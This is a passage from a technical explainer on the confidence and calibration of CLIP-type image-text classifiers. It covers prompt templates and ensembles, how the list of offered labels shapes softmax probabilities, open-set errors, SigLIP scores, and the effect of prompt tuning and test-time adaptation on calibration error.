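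Damirchi and colleagues found that adding the category to the prompt raised confidence slightly, which they attribute to less ambiguity. The GPT-3 descriptions, which they found long, narrative and often missing features visible in a photograph, lowered it a great deal. These descriptions also left out the class name, so the comparison does not separate the effect of length from that of losing the name. It also does not include accuracy or calibration error for each kind of text. Accuracy may have fallen too, in which case the lower confidence may have been justified.

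*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023) found a related effect in the raw similarities. Texts about as specific as the training captions scored highest. Texts that named several objects in the image scored higher than texts that named one, and overly detailed captions scored lower than normal ones. A correct single label could score lower than a wrong caption designed to be hard to reject. A label list that mixes bare names with full descriptions therefore favours some classes because of how their texts are written, as with the screw and the metal nail. The text should take the same form for every class.

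### Averaging several templates

A prompt ensemble uses several templates for each class, so that the result depends less on any one wording. Radford and colleagues build the classifier in these steps:

1. Put the class name into each of $M$ templates and encode the $M$ sentences.
2. Rescale each embedding to length one.
3. Average the $M$ embeddings.
4. Rescale the average to length one and use it as the embedding of the class.

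Averaging shortens the vector unless all the templates give the same embedding, so the fourth step is needed to obtain a proper cosine. If $\bar{u}_k$ is the average for class $k$ before the last step, and $s_{k,m}$ is the image's cosine with template $m$ for that class, the final cosine is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{\lVert \bar{u}_k \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} s_{k,m}$$

A prompt ensemble averages the unit-length text embeddings of a class's templates and rescales the result to unit length. Its cosine with an image is therefore the average of the templates' cosines divided by the length of the averaged vector. The more the templates' embeddings differ, the shorter that vector is and the more the division raises a positive cosine.

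One could instead run the softmax separately for each template and average the probabilities. The two methods can give very different confidence. Suppose there are two labels and two templates, and the two embeddings of each class have a cosine of 0.9 with each other:

| | Cosine with dog | Cosine with wolf | Probability of dog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template 1 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 99% |
| Template 2 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 27% |
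| Average of the two probabilities | | | 63% |
| Average of the cosines | 0.270 | 0.250 | 88% |
| Average of the embeddings, rescaled | 0.277 | 0.256 | 89% |

Averaging the probabilities gives "dog" 63% because the second template's prediction of "wolf" counts as much as the first template's near-certain prediction of "dog". Averaging cosines or embeddings keeps the size of each lead, so the large lead under template 1 outweighs the small one under template 2. Rescaling the averaged embeddings to unit length barely matters here. If the two wolf embeddings had a cosine of 0.8 instead, their average would be shorter, so rescaling would raise the cosine for "wolf" to 0.264 and lower the probability of "dog" to 79%.

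Radford and colleagues averaged embeddings because the user then stores only one vector per class, and classifying an image takes no more computation than with a single template. *Making Better Mistakes in CLIP-Based Zero-Shot Classification with Hierarchy-Aware Language Prompts* (2025) compared this method with averaging logits. Averaging embeddings was at most 0.3 points less accurate on two datasets and 1 to 3 points more accurate on two others, though averaging logits made less severe mistakes on the latter two. The comparison covers only accuracy and the severity of mistakes, so it does not show which method gives better calibrated confidence.

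The accuracy gains from prompt templates are well established. In 2021 Radford and colleagues reported that "a photo of a" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and that an ensemble of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. Ge and colleagues found a similar total gain for ViT-B/16, from 64.18% with bare names to 68.48% with the 80 templates. Tu and colleagues found that sets of 1, 5 and 30 templates lowered CLIP's accuracy.

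Calibration doesn't improve in the same way. Yoon and colleagues compared "a photo of a" with an ensemble that averaged the logits of four similar templates, varied by swapping "photo" for "picture" and "a" for "the". They did not fit a temperature for either.

| Model and test data | Accuracy, one template | Accuracy, four | ECE, one template | ECE, four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16, eleven datasets | 63.7% | 64.2% | 4.43% | 5.82% |
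| ViT-B/16, four ImageNet variants | 57.2% | 58.4% | 5.04% | 6.10% |
| ResNet-50, eleven datasets | 55.9% | 57.1% | 5.61% | 5.58% |
| ResNet-50, four ImageNet variants | 40.6% | 42.0% | 7.46% | 9.06% |

Average accuracy rose in all four comparisons, while ECE rose in three and hardly changed in the fourth. For ViT-B/16, ECE rose on nine of the eleven datasets. The effect also depended on the model: on textures, the ensemble raised ECE from 8.5% to 13.8% for ViT-B/16 but lowered it from 9.9% to 4.5% for ResNet-50. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these figures don't show which one the ensembles had. In either case, a temperature fitted for one template may be wrong for an ensemble, so it is safer to fit it again after averaging.

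### Punctuation, case and word order

Changes much smaller than a new template also move text embeddings. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how such changes affect image search. They had seven CLIP-type models rank about a million video frames for each of 190 queries from a yearly video search competition, then edited the queries in three ways and repeated the ranking. Lexical edits changed case, punctuation or spelling. Syntactic edits reduced a query to its keywords or nouns, sometimes in shuffled order. Semantic edits replaced words with synonyms or paraphrased the whole query.

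The measure of instability is 0 if the two rankings are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, with more weight on the top ranks. The baseline estimate in the statistical model was 0.568. Paraphrasing queries and reducing them to keywords changed the rankings most, while shuffling the words had less effect than removing some of them. Lexical edits changed the rankings least, but even adding a full stop to a query altered the results.

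Tran and Rossetto also divided the instability by the distance the text embedding had moved, a measure they call brittleness. Lexical edits were the most brittle because they changed the rankings a lot while moving the embedding only a little. They list case among the main problems but report that most of the models ignore it and returned identical rankings for upper and lower case, so the finding about punctuation applies more widely. The least brittle models were one with a large language model as its text encoder and another fine-tuned to withstand spelling changes, but both were still somewhat brittle.

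These figures probably overstate the risk for classification. Among a million frames, many have almost the same cosine similarity to the query, so a tiny shift can reorder them. A classifier compares one image with a short list of labels, and an extra full stop in the template moves all the label embeddings, often in similar directions, so part of the change cancels out. Tran and Rossetto didn't measure classification confidence, but such a small edit could still change the prediction when two labels are nearly tied.

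### Agreement between templates as a warning sign

Since wording can change a prediction, a prediction that stays the same across different wordings should be more trustworthy. Ge and colleagues turned this idea into a confidence score that needs no labels or training. In its simplest form, the score is the share of templates that give the same top label as the bare class name. If 60 of 80 templates give that label, the score is 0.75.

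The main experiments did not require choosing a threshold. Each image was classified four times, using the class names alone, the average of the first 40 templates, the average of the last 40, and the average of all 80. The image was also mirrored left to right and classified again. A prediction was marked unreliable if the four text versions disagreed or the mirrored image got a different label.

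On ImageNet, CLIP with bare class names classified 21.58% of the marked images correctly, compared with 64.18% of all images. Ge and colleagues then reworded the labels for the marked images only, which raised accuracy by 17.13 points on those images and 3.60 points overall. These figures imply that they marked about 21% of all images, that CLIP was right on about 76% of the rest, and that a little under half of its errors were on marked images. The method finds a group of predictions that are mostly wrong, but it misses many confident mistakes that stay the same under every wording.

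Ge and colleagues also used the score to rank predictions by how likely they were to be correct. Its AUROC for separating correct from incorrect predictions was above 0.8, against about 0.7 for the highest cosine. The highest cosine is a weak baseline because it ignores how far the top label leads the runner-up. Two images with a top cosine of 0.27 get the same value even if the top label leads by 0.02 in one and by 0.001 in the other. The softmax probability uses that lead, but the main comparison doesn't include softmax, so the score's advantage over a well-calibrated softmax could be smaller.

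Some of the disagreement also comes from poor bare class names, which a user can correct directly. Averaging the 80 templates alone raised accuracy on the marked images from 21.58% to 41.05%. The agreement score still did better than the ensemble's highest cosine similarity.

Most of the computation happens before any image is processed. With 80 templates and 1,000 classes, the text encoder has to encode 80,000 sentences, though only once per label list. Each image then needs a second pass through the image encoder for its mirrored copy, which roughly doubles the computation per image, and a comparison with four sets of class embeddings instead of one.

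### When a simple template is enough

Much of the effort spent on prompts is unnecessary for calibration if the user has fitted a temperature. Levine and colleagues found that a given model's best temperature stayed about the same across prompts, and Tu and colleagues found that "a photo of a" followed by the class name is enough for calibration after temperature scaling. These findings are compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, who compared templates without fitting a temperature for each. A fitted temperature corrects for a template that shrinks or stretches all the gaps between class scores by a similar factor.

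Temperature scaling cannot fix an ambiguous label such as "tusker" or separate two classes that are both called "crane". A sensible order is to make the class names unambiguous, start with the template "a photo of a", and then fit the temperature on a few dozen labelled images. A prompt ensemble is worth adding for accuracy, but the temperature then needs to be fitted again. Checking whether different prompts give the same prediction is most useful where mistakes are serious and a person can review the flagged images, because it uses information that a single softmax output does not contain.

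## Why confidence depends on the list of labels offered

Even with clear class names, a good template and a fitted temperature, CLIP's confidence in the same label for the same image depends on which other labels the user lists.

### What happens when a label comes or goes

The softmax divides every label's exponential by the same sum. That sum cancels out when one compares two labels:

$$\frac{p_j}{p_k} = \exp\bigl(100\,(s_j - s_k)\bigr)$$

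In the running example, "dog" has a cosine of 0.27 and "wolf" 0.25, so "dog" gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability of "wolf" on any list that contains both. Their combined probability depends on the other labels in the list. In the table below, the photograph and its cosines stay fixed and only the list of labels changes.

| Label | Cosine | List: dog, wolf, cat | List: dog, cat | List: dog, husky, wolf, cat |
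| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.27 | 88% | 99.9% | 57% |
| husky | 0.265 | | | 35% |
| wolf | 0.25 | 12% | | 8% |
| cat | 0.20 | 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Deleting "wolf" raises CLIP's top probability to almost 1, though the image is the same. Adding "husky" lowers the probability of "dog" by 31 percentage points, though a husky is a dog. A new label always lowers the probabilities of all the old ones by the same factor. It can therefore make a right answer wrong, but it can correct a wrong answer only if the new label is the right one.

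Long lists also lower confidence because every label adds to the softmax denominator. With a logit scale of 100, if the top label's cosine similarity is 0.05 higher than that of each of the other $K-1$ labels, its probability is $1/(1 + (K-1)e^{-5})$. That is 99% on a list of two, 94% on a list of ten, 60% on a list of 100 and 13% on a list of 1,000. On real lists, most labels score much further below the top one, so a few labels with scores close to the top usually matter more than the list's length.

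The most serious case is a list that lacks the correct label. Suppose a photograph of a wolf has cosines of 0.28 with "wolf", 0.24 with "dog" and 0.19 with "cat". With all three labels listed, CLIP gives "wolf" 98%. If the user lists only "dog" and "cat", CLIP gives "dog" 99%. That is more than the 88% it gave the photograph of a real dog, which had a higher cosine with "dog" but was scored with "wolf" also on the list. Temperature scaling barely helps, since a $T$ of 1.5 only lowers the 99% to 97%.

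### What the probability stands for

The softmax behaves like this because of the batch-matching task. Let $p(t)$ be the fraction of all training texts that are $t$, and $p(t \mid i)$ the probability that $t$ accompanies the image $i$. In a batch of $N$ texts, one came with the image and the others are drawn at random.

1. If text $j$ is the true one, the probability of drawing this batch is $p(t_j \mid i)$ times the product of $p(t_l)$ over all the other texts.
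2. Dividing by the product of $p(t_l)$ over all $N$ texts, which is the same for every $j$, leaves the ratio $r_j = p(t_j \mid i)/p(t_j)$.
3. The true text is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability that it is text $j$ is $r_j / \sum_k r_k$.

CLIP's softmax has the same form, with $\exp(100\,s_j)$ where the ratio stands. The training loss is lowest when the softmax gives the true probabilities, so in an ideal model

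$$100\, s(i,t) = \log \frac{p(i,t)}{p(i)\,p(t)} + \text{constant}$$

The fraction is the same ratio written symmetrically, and it measures how much more often the image and the text occur together than they would by chance. A ratio of 50 means that the text occurs with this image 50 times as often as with a random one. *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025) gives this interpretation, drawing on older theory of contrastive learning.

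They also checked it on artificial data, where the true ratios are known. They made 8 or 16 labels, drew "images" (lists of 2 to 512 numbers) from a bell-shaped distribution around each label's centre, and trained small encoders with CLIP's loss. The encoders recovered the true ratios almost perfectly in all ten settings, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. Training with this loss can therefore produce the true ratios, but the experiment doesn't show that the full-size model has learned them. The fitted temperatures above 1 suggest that the ratios in real models are too extreme. With $T = 1.5$, the evidence for "dog" over "wolf" shrinks from 7.4:1 to 3.8:1.

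Bayes' rule turns the ratios into probabilities of classes. If $\pi_k$ is how common class $k$ is among the images in question, then

$$P(k \mid i) = \frac{\pi_k\, r_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \pi_j\, r_j}$$

CLIP's softmax is this formula with every $\pi_k$ equal. The 88% for "dog" therefore estimates how likely "dog" is, assuming that exactly one of these three labels is true and that all three were equally likely before seeing the image. The formula for the ratios does not depend on the list, which would explain why Levine and colleagues found about the same best temperature for label sets of 10 to 1,000 classes.

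### Where real tasks break the assumptions

The wolf photograph violates the assumption that one of the listed labels is correct. The softmax has no entry for "something else", so it divides all the probability among the listed labels, with most going to the closest match.

Synonyms break the assumption that only one label is true. If a photograph of a sofa has cosines of 0.27 for "sofa" and 0.25 for "bed", "sofa" gets 88%. Adding "couch", also at 0.27, gives "sofa" and "couch" 47% each. Either one alone now looks doubtful, but together they have 94%, more than "sofa" had before. Listing a class under two names doubles its prior weight.

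Nested labels cause a similar problem. If the photograph in the first table does show a husky, "dog" and "husky" are both right, and their combined 92% is the better guide to whether the animal is a dog. Images that show several things also cause trouble. If a photograph shows a dog and a ball, and the two labels have the same cosine with the image, each gets 50%, even if both objects are plainly there. For such images, *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bayesian Conditional Priors* (2026) treats CLIP's softmax output only as a first estimate of whether each class is present, then refines it with better priors.

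Unequal class frequencies can reverse a prediction. If a forest camera photographs ten wolves for every dog, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of "wolf" by ten, which gives "wolf" 57% and "dog" 42% for the image in the running example. For any list of labels, the correction adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to its logit. A tenfold difference in frequency shifts the gap between two logits by 2.3, equivalent to a cosine difference of 0.023, so the correction matters most when the top labels have similar scores. The class correction by Seol and colleagues instead subtracts the logarithm of each class's estimated share of the predictions.

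Finally, the ratios reflect images and captions from the web, where "a photo of a dog" accompanies a certain kind of picture. Dogs in infrared images may look quite different.

### Longer lists cost accuracy

In *Delving into the Openness of CLIP*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2022) measured how extra labels affect the classification of images whose true label stays on the list. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose 100 classes form 20 groups of five, such as insects or flowers. They classified the images of one group using only its own five labels, then gradually added the labels of other groups, all of which were wrong for those images.

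For the insects, the accuracy of a ViT-B/32 fell from 81.2% with five labels to 57.0% with all 100. Averaged over the stages of the expansion, accuracy fell by 21 points for medium-sized mammals but only half a point for flowers, evidently because few labels in the other groups compete with the flower names. Across all groups, average accuracy fell from 78.0% to 68.9%. Larger models lost somewhat less. A prompt ensemble reduced the drop by less than a point, so better wording did not solve the problem.

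Part of this drop is unavoidable. Choosing among 100 labels is harder than choosing among five, and the assumption that all 100 are equally common is wrong when the images show only insects. But Ren and colleagues showed that the length of the list alone doesn't explain the drop. On CIFAR data, adding three class names chosen to do harm severely reduced accuracy. They traced the losses to small margins. The right text often scores so little above the others that a new text can overtake it. CLIP did match images of the newly added classes with their names.

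A label list should therefore contain what could plausibly occur and little else. If the list is too short, the wolf problem returns, and the user usually can't tell this from the output.

### Testing images whose true label is missing

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured how often image-text models give confident wrong answers when the correct label is missing from the list, and how well confidence scores separate these from correct answers. They ran each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through a classifier twice. The first run offered all 1,000 class names. The second left out the correct one, so every answer was wrong. A good confidence score should be higher for the correct answers from the first run than for the wrong answers from the second.

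CLIP, as a ViT-B/32, classified 31,023 images correctly in the first run, an accuracy of 62.1%. Three scores separated these from the 50,000 errors moderately well at best:

| Score | AUROC | Precision when keeping 95% of correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest softmax probability | 79.7% | 46.2% |
| Highest cosine similarity | 72.2% | 42.5% |
| Entropy (how evenly the probability is spread) | 80.2% | 45.4% |

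Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. Accepting everything would give 38%, because 31,023 of the 81,023 answers are correct, so the softmax threshold raises precision by only eight points. The figures imply that this threshold accepts about 34,300 of the 50,000 errors, or 69%. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of accepted answers correct would keep only 3.4% of the correct ones, about 1,050 images.

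Five other classifiers did little better. The best, LanguageBind, had an accuracy of 78.5% and reached 58.4% precision using entropy as the score. More accurate models generally separated their errors from their correct predictions better. In all five models that Miller and colleagues tested with both scores, softmax beat the highest cosine similarity, by 2.3 to 8.6 points of AUROC.

Softmax probably beats the raw cosine on ImageNet, despite failing in the wolf example, because ImageNet's list contains many similar labels. It has well over a hundred breeds of dog, so when one breed is missing, the probability is split among several similar ones and the top probability falls. With the list "dog, cat", a wolf image has only one similar label, so the top probability stays high. The raw cosine doesn't depend on the other labels, but it does depend on how well an image matches texts in general.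 In the ideal model of the previous sections, the constant would be the same for every image and text, so the raw cosine would be comparable between images. The weak result for cosine suggests that this isn't true of the real CLIP.

It also makes this a hard test, since the remaining labels nearly always include some closely related to the missing one. Images unrelated to every label may be easier to reject, and a different score may work best for them.

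Errors caused by a missing label are harder to filter out than ordinary mistakes. Miller and colleagues used the same softmax score to separate right from wrong answers on images whose true label was on the list. The AUROC was 80.7%, close to the 79.7% above, but at 95% precision the threshold kept 30.0% of the correct answers instead of 3.4%. They attribute this gap to overconfident errors when the label is missing. It is also partly due to the number of errors, because there were 50,000 with the label removed and 18,977 ordinary mistakes, and more errors make any given precision harder to reach.

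Object detectors that take written labels have the same weakness. Miller and colleagues tested seven of them on 4,952 photographs, each time removing the labels of the objects in the picture. The detectors each made between about 113,000 and 1.5 million false detections. When the confidence threshold kept 95% of the correct detections, at best 21.9% of the remaining detections were correct.

### Filling the list with extra words

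If a missing label causes the error, adding more labels might catch it. Miller and colleagues first tried adding random strings of two to eight letters, such as "braxl", and had the system reject any image that matched one of these strings best.

| Random words added | Errors left (of 50,000) | Accuracy with the true label listed | Precision when keeping 95% of correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
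| 0 | 50,000 | 62.1% | 46.2% |
| 500 | 41,428 | 59.9% | 48.1% |
| 2,500 | 35,092 | 57.3% | 49.8% |

With 2,500 random words in the label list, CLIP rejected 30% of the images whose label was missing, but it also lost about 2,400 correct answers. Precision barely rose because the random words mostly caught low-confidence errors, which a threshold would have removed anyway, and left the confident errors in place. ImageBind, which also embeds sound and other kinds of data, gained more. Its errors fell to 22,872, while its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%.

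Real words did worse when Miller and colleagues extended the ImageNet list with WordNet classes related to the existing ones but not their closest relatives. Accuracy and the ability to recognise errors both declined as the list grew. Miller and colleagues conclude that offering a whole vocabulary of nouns may not be a workable solution. This follows from the arithmetic, because a related word that is wrong for the image lowers the probability of the right label by the same proportion as that of a wrong one. The result applies to words added without regard to their distance from the real classes. Methods that select their negative labels do considerably better.

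### SigLIP's score for a single pair

In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, which introduced SigLIP, Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) treat every combination of an image and a text in the batch as a separate yes-or-no question: do these two belong together? The score is

$$q(i,t) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\bigl(-(a\,s(i,t) + b)\bigr)}$$

where $a$ is a multiplier like CLIP's and $b$ is a bias, and training adjusts both. A batch of 16,000 pairs contains 16,000 matches and about 268 million mismatches, so nearly all the right answers are "no". Zhai and colleagues therefore start $b$ at −10, which makes the scores low from the beginning. The bias improved accuracy on all three datasets on which they tested it.

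Because no other label appears in the formula, the score for "dog" is the same on every list. It can also be low for all of them. Take invented values of $a = 100$ and $b = -13$, and two images whose cosines differ by a constant 0.05:

| Label | Image A: cosine | Image A: sigmoid score | Image B: cosine | Image B: sigmoid score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dog | 0.145 | 82% | 0.095 | 3% |
| wolf | 0.125 | 38% | 0.075 | 0.4% |
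| cat | 0.075 | 0.4% | 0.025 | under 0.1% |

A softmax would give "dog" 88% for both images, but the sigmoid scores show that image B matches none of the labels well. Sigmoid scores don't have to add up to 100%, so they also suit images with several objects.

They are still not probabilities that the image shows a dog. Uchiyama and colleagues derive what an ideal SigLIP score equals:

$$q(i,t) = \frac{r}{r + \nu}$$

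Here $r$ is the same ratio as before, and $\nu$ is the number of wrong texts per image in a training batch. The score is the probability that the text came with the image rather than being one of the $\nu$ random texts. The same image and text, with a ratio of 1,000, would score 50% after training with 1,000 wrong texts per image, but only 3% after training with 32,767. Common captions score especially low. If a caption makes up a thousandth of all texts, its ratio cannot exceed 1,000, so with the larger batch its ideal score never exceeds 3%, even for an image it fits perfectly.

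Zhai and colleagues observed this dependence when they trained models on batches of 16,000 and ignored some of the mismatched pairs, leaving as few as 1.6 for every true pair. With fewer mismatches, the learned bias and the average logits generally rose. They also call the assumption that texts from other pairs are unrelated to the image "noisy and imperfect", since a batch may well contain several captions that fit the same photograph. To get a calibrated probability from SigLIP, one therefore has to refit the multiplier and the bias on labelled images from the task, preferably with a separate bias for each label, since classes differ in frequency.

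In practice, SigLIP often loses its independence from the list of labels because its scores are usually put through a softmax over the candidate labels, as *BiCLIP* (2026) describes. The bias is the same for every label, so it cancels out, and the confidence depends on the list exactly as CLIP's does.

The measured advantage of the sigmoid score is small. The table gives Miller and colleagues' AUROC results for two kinds of error in four of their models.

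| Model and score | Accuracy | AUROC, true label missing | AUROC, true label listed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, softmax | 62.1% | 79.7% | 80.7% |
| ImageBind, softmax | 76.8% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| LanguageBind, softmax | 78.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| SigLIP, sigmoid | 75.7% | 81.0% | 70.2% |

SigLIP did slightly better than CLIP when the label was missing, but it was also far more accurate, and two softmax models with accuracy similar to SigLIP's did better still. When the label was listed, SigLIP's score separated right answers from wrong ones much less well. The sigmoid score ranks images in the same order as their highest cosine, so it too is unaffected by a close runner-up. These models differ in size and training data as well as in their scores, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the sigmoid.

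The score also doesn't always match the theory. In the artificial experiment by Uchiyama and colleagues, the sigmoid loss recovered the true ratios with an $R^2$ between 0.09 and 0.99, depending on the setting, while CLIP's loss always reached at least 0.99. *Language as a Label* suggests that SigLIP leaves smaller gaps between the top labels because its training doesn't make texts compete with each other, which would explain why a single temperature helped it less. But SigLIP got at most 36.5% of the three-way choices in that study right, barely above chance, so its confidences there are weak evidence about SigLIP in general.

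A sensible approach is to choose the label with the softmax, then use the sigmoid score to check separately whether that label fits the image at all. Both scores still need a threshold set on labelled images.

### Broad labels and their subclasses

Sometimes the list is complete but its labels are too broad. One class in a coarse version of CIFAR-100 is called "large man-made outdoor things" and contains bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers. Few captions use such a phrase, so it makes a poor label for any of them. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLS*, replace such labels with narrower ones and convert the answer back:

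1. List the subclasses of each class, such as "bridge" and "castle", from an existing hierarchy or by asking GPT-3.
2. Run the softmax over all the subclasses of all classes together.
3. Run a second softmax over the original broad labels.
4. Multiply each subclass's probability by that of its parent class.
5. Find the subclass with the highest product and answer with its parent.

The fourth step guards against bad subclass names. If CLIP is confident about the broad class, a stray match with a subclass of another class loses most of its weight. Novack and colleagues justify the step by citing evidence that large models are well calibrated, but the comparison of training sets showed that this is true of only some CLIP-type models.

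With the true ImageNet subclasses, accuracy rose much more for broad labels than for narrow ones. It rose from 67.4% to 97.1% at the top of ImageNet's hierarchy and from 49.5% to 80.3% four levels down. Six levels down, where 96% of the labels had no subclasses left, it rose from 63.0% to 65.1%. On the coarse CIFAR set, it rose from 59.6% to 85.3%.

Those figures assume that the user knows which subclasses occur in the images. With subclasses from GPT-3, accuracy on the CIFAR set reached only 65.0%, and on most other datasets the gain was between zero and two points. The method needs no training, only a longer label list, but a user without a reliable hierarchy can expect a modest improvement.

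Novack and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration, and the products in step four are not usable as confidences. Suppose a class gets 80% in the softmax over broad labels, and its only subclass gets 80% in the softmax over subclass labels. The product is 64%. If there is one other class, and it and its only subclass each get 20%, rescaling the products to add up to one gives the first class 94%, because the same evidence from the image is counted twice.

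A more natural confidence for a broad class like "dog" is the sum of the probabilities of its subclasses, such as "husky". But the sum favours classes with more entries, the same problem that synonyms cause. If a list has ten breeds of dog and two of cat, and an image matches all twelve equally well, "dog" gets 83%. Dividing each subclass's weight by the number of subclasses in its class, before normalising, gives dog and cat equal odds. Whether equal odds are right depends on how common dogs and cats are among the images. As with a prompt ensemble, fitting the temperature on the final output is safer.

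## How fine-tuning and test-time adaptation disturb calibration

Many users adapt CLIP to their task, which usually makes it more accurate. Adaptation also changes the gaps between the logits, so a temperature that calibrated the original model may not calibrate the adapted one.

### Two ways to adapt CLIP

The first way to adapt the model needs a few labelled images. Prompt learning replaces the words of the template with a few vectors and trains them to give the correct labels high probabilities. The same vectors come before every class name, and both encoders stay frozen. The best-known method is CoOp. Adapters such as CLIP-Adapter instead add a small trainable network that modifies the image embeddings.

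The second way needs no labels. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adjusts the prompt separately for each test image:

1. Make 63 randomly altered copies of the image, which gives 64 views including the original.
2. Classify every view and keep the 10% with the lowest entropy, the measure of how evenly the probability is spread.
3. Average the probabilities of the kept views.
4. Change the prompt vectors by one gradient step that lowers the entropy of this average.
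5. Classify the original image with the changed prompt, then reset the prompt for the next image.

### Why lower entropy means higher confidence

The entropy of a set of probabilities is $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. It is highest when all labels are equally likely and zero when one label has 100%. If CLIP gives "dog" 60% and "wolf" 40%, the entropy is 0.67. At 80% and 20%, it is 0.50. The formula doesn't use the true label, so an entropy loss falls by the same amount whether the animal is a dog or a wolf. The ordinary training loss, the negative logarithm of the true label's probability, would rise from 0.92 to 1.61 if the animal were a wolf.

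With two labels and a logit gap $g$ between them, the slope of the entropy is

$$\frac{dH}{dg} = -g\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the leading label. The slope is negative whenever $g$ is positive, so lowering the entropy always means widening the lead of the label that is already ahead.

TPT can still improve accuracy because it minimises the entropy of the average prediction across views. That entropy equals the average entropy of the single views plus a term for how much the views disagree. A prompt can therefore lower the loss by making the views agree, which may well correct a mistake, or by making every view more confident, and the loss does not favour agreement over added confidence.

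Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration*, found that test-time prompt tuning lowered entropy by an average of 0.50 for images that CLIP classified correctly and 0.44 for those it got wrong. On a dataset of textures, the average confidence of the wrong answers was 61%. They also found that the averaged views and the original image led to different labels for 20.9% of images, so the step that sharpens the views only loosely controls the answer the user receives.

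Most of the added confidence comes on images whose predicted label does not change. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the ImageNet-A images on which the adapted model kept CLIP's original label. For TPT, these were 83% of all images. Because the labels stayed the same, so did accuracy, but average confidence rose by 12.9 percentage points and ECE by 10.5 points.

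### What the accuracy gain costs

Jiang and colleagues tested five test-time adaptation methods on four variants of ImageNet, using CLIP with a ViT-B/16. The methods adjust different parts of the classifier, but all five raised both average accuracy and average ECE.

| Method | What it adjusts | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after entropy correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | nothing | 57.2% | 4.97% | |
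| TDA | adds a store of earlier test images | 58.5% | 10.93% | 5.59% |
| TPT | prompt vectors | 59.8% | 12.09% | 5.64% |
| TPS | class embeddings | 63.2% | 28.47% | 8.19% |
| DPE | class embeddings from text and images | 63.9% | 22.37% | 6.68% |
| DLAE | logits | 64.1% | 21.47% | 6.67% |

TPS raised accuracy by six points and expected calibration error (ECE) by more than 23 points. If nearly all of the adapted model's ECE is overconfidence, the model is about 92% confident on average and right 63% of the time. Higher accuracy doesn't always come with the same loss of calibration, since DLAE was more accurate than TPS and had a lower ECE.

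Sharpening does not harm calibration where zero-shot CLIP is underconfident. On Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects, zero-shot CLIP's accuracy exceeded its confidence, and DPE reduced its ECE from 5.07% to 1.69%.

The last column of the table shows the correction that Jiang and colleagues propose, Zero-Shot-Anchored Entropy Calibration. It treats the original model's entropy on each image as a floor:

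1. Classify the image with the original CLIP and with the adapted one, and compute both entropies.
2. If the adapted entropy is lower, find the smallest temperature $T \ge 1$ that brings it back up to the original value, and divide the adapted logits by it.
3. Otherwise, leave the adapted output alone.

Suppose there are two labels and the original CLIP favors "dog" by one logit, which gives a confidence of 73%. After adaptation the lead is three logits and the confidence is 95%. Dividing the logits by $T = 3$ restores 73%. If adaptation had switched the answer to "wolf" with a lead of three logits, the same correction would give "wolf" 73%. The correction keeps the adapted model's answers, and therefore its accuracy, but returns its certainty to the original CLIP's level. With more than two labels, the top probability may not return exactly to its old value, because entropy depends on all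 the probabilities.

Jiang and colleagues tested each part of the rule separately, averaging results over ImageNet and the four variants. Uncorrected TPT had an ECE of 11.60%. Correcting only the sharpened predictions lowered it to 5.16%, while correcting only the predictions that had become less certain gave 11.82%. However, the rule also removes deserved confidence. On Caltech101 it undid DPE's improvement and raised the ECE from 1.69% to 5.38%.

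### Trained classes and new classes

Prompts trained on labelled images cause a different problem, because users often apply them to classes that were not in the training set. Researchers test this by splitting a dataset's classes in half, training on 16 images per class from one half, and testing on both. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2024) uses this test on eleven datasets. KgCoOp adds a loss term to CoOp that keeps the learned prompt's embeddings close to those of a handwritten prompt.

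| Method | Accuracy, trained classes | Accuracy, new classes | ECE, trained classes | ECE, new classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.5% | 74.3% | 3.58% | 4.61% |
| CoOp | 83.0% | 61.7% | 3.07% | 14.58% |
| KgCoOp | 82.3% | 72.2% | 5.82% | 4.48% |

CoOp's training loss penalizes each image's similarity to all the wrong labels. The image embeddings are frozen, so training can only reduce this similarity by moving the class embeddings apart. New classes share the same prompt vectors, so their embeddings spread out too, and confidence rises on both trained and new classes. Accuracy also rises on the trained classes, so the model stays calibrated there, but it becomes overconfident on the new ones.

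KgCoOp keeps the text embeddings of the classes from spreading apart and holds confidence near its original level. That level is appropriate for the new classes, but the model is underconfident on the trained classes because its accuracy on them has risen by 13 points.

Wang and colleagues' averages show CoOp's accuracy on new classes dropping by more than 12 points, though they describe it as nearly unchanged. A good part of the overconfidence must therefore come from lost accuracy. Their remedy is to penalise, during training, any change in the embeddings of WordNet nouns that are not among the trained classes. With this addition, CoOp's ECE on new classes fell to 6.49% and its accuracy there recovered to 72.0%. In a separate comparison, the choice of nouns mattered little, with an ECE of 7.33% for random nouns and 7.09% for nouns related to the trained classes.

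Adapters have received less attention. Wang and colleagues measured CLIP-Adapter on four datasets and found an average ECE of 4.21% on trained classes and 6.71% on new ones. CoOp's ECE is also higher on new classes, but by a much larger margin.

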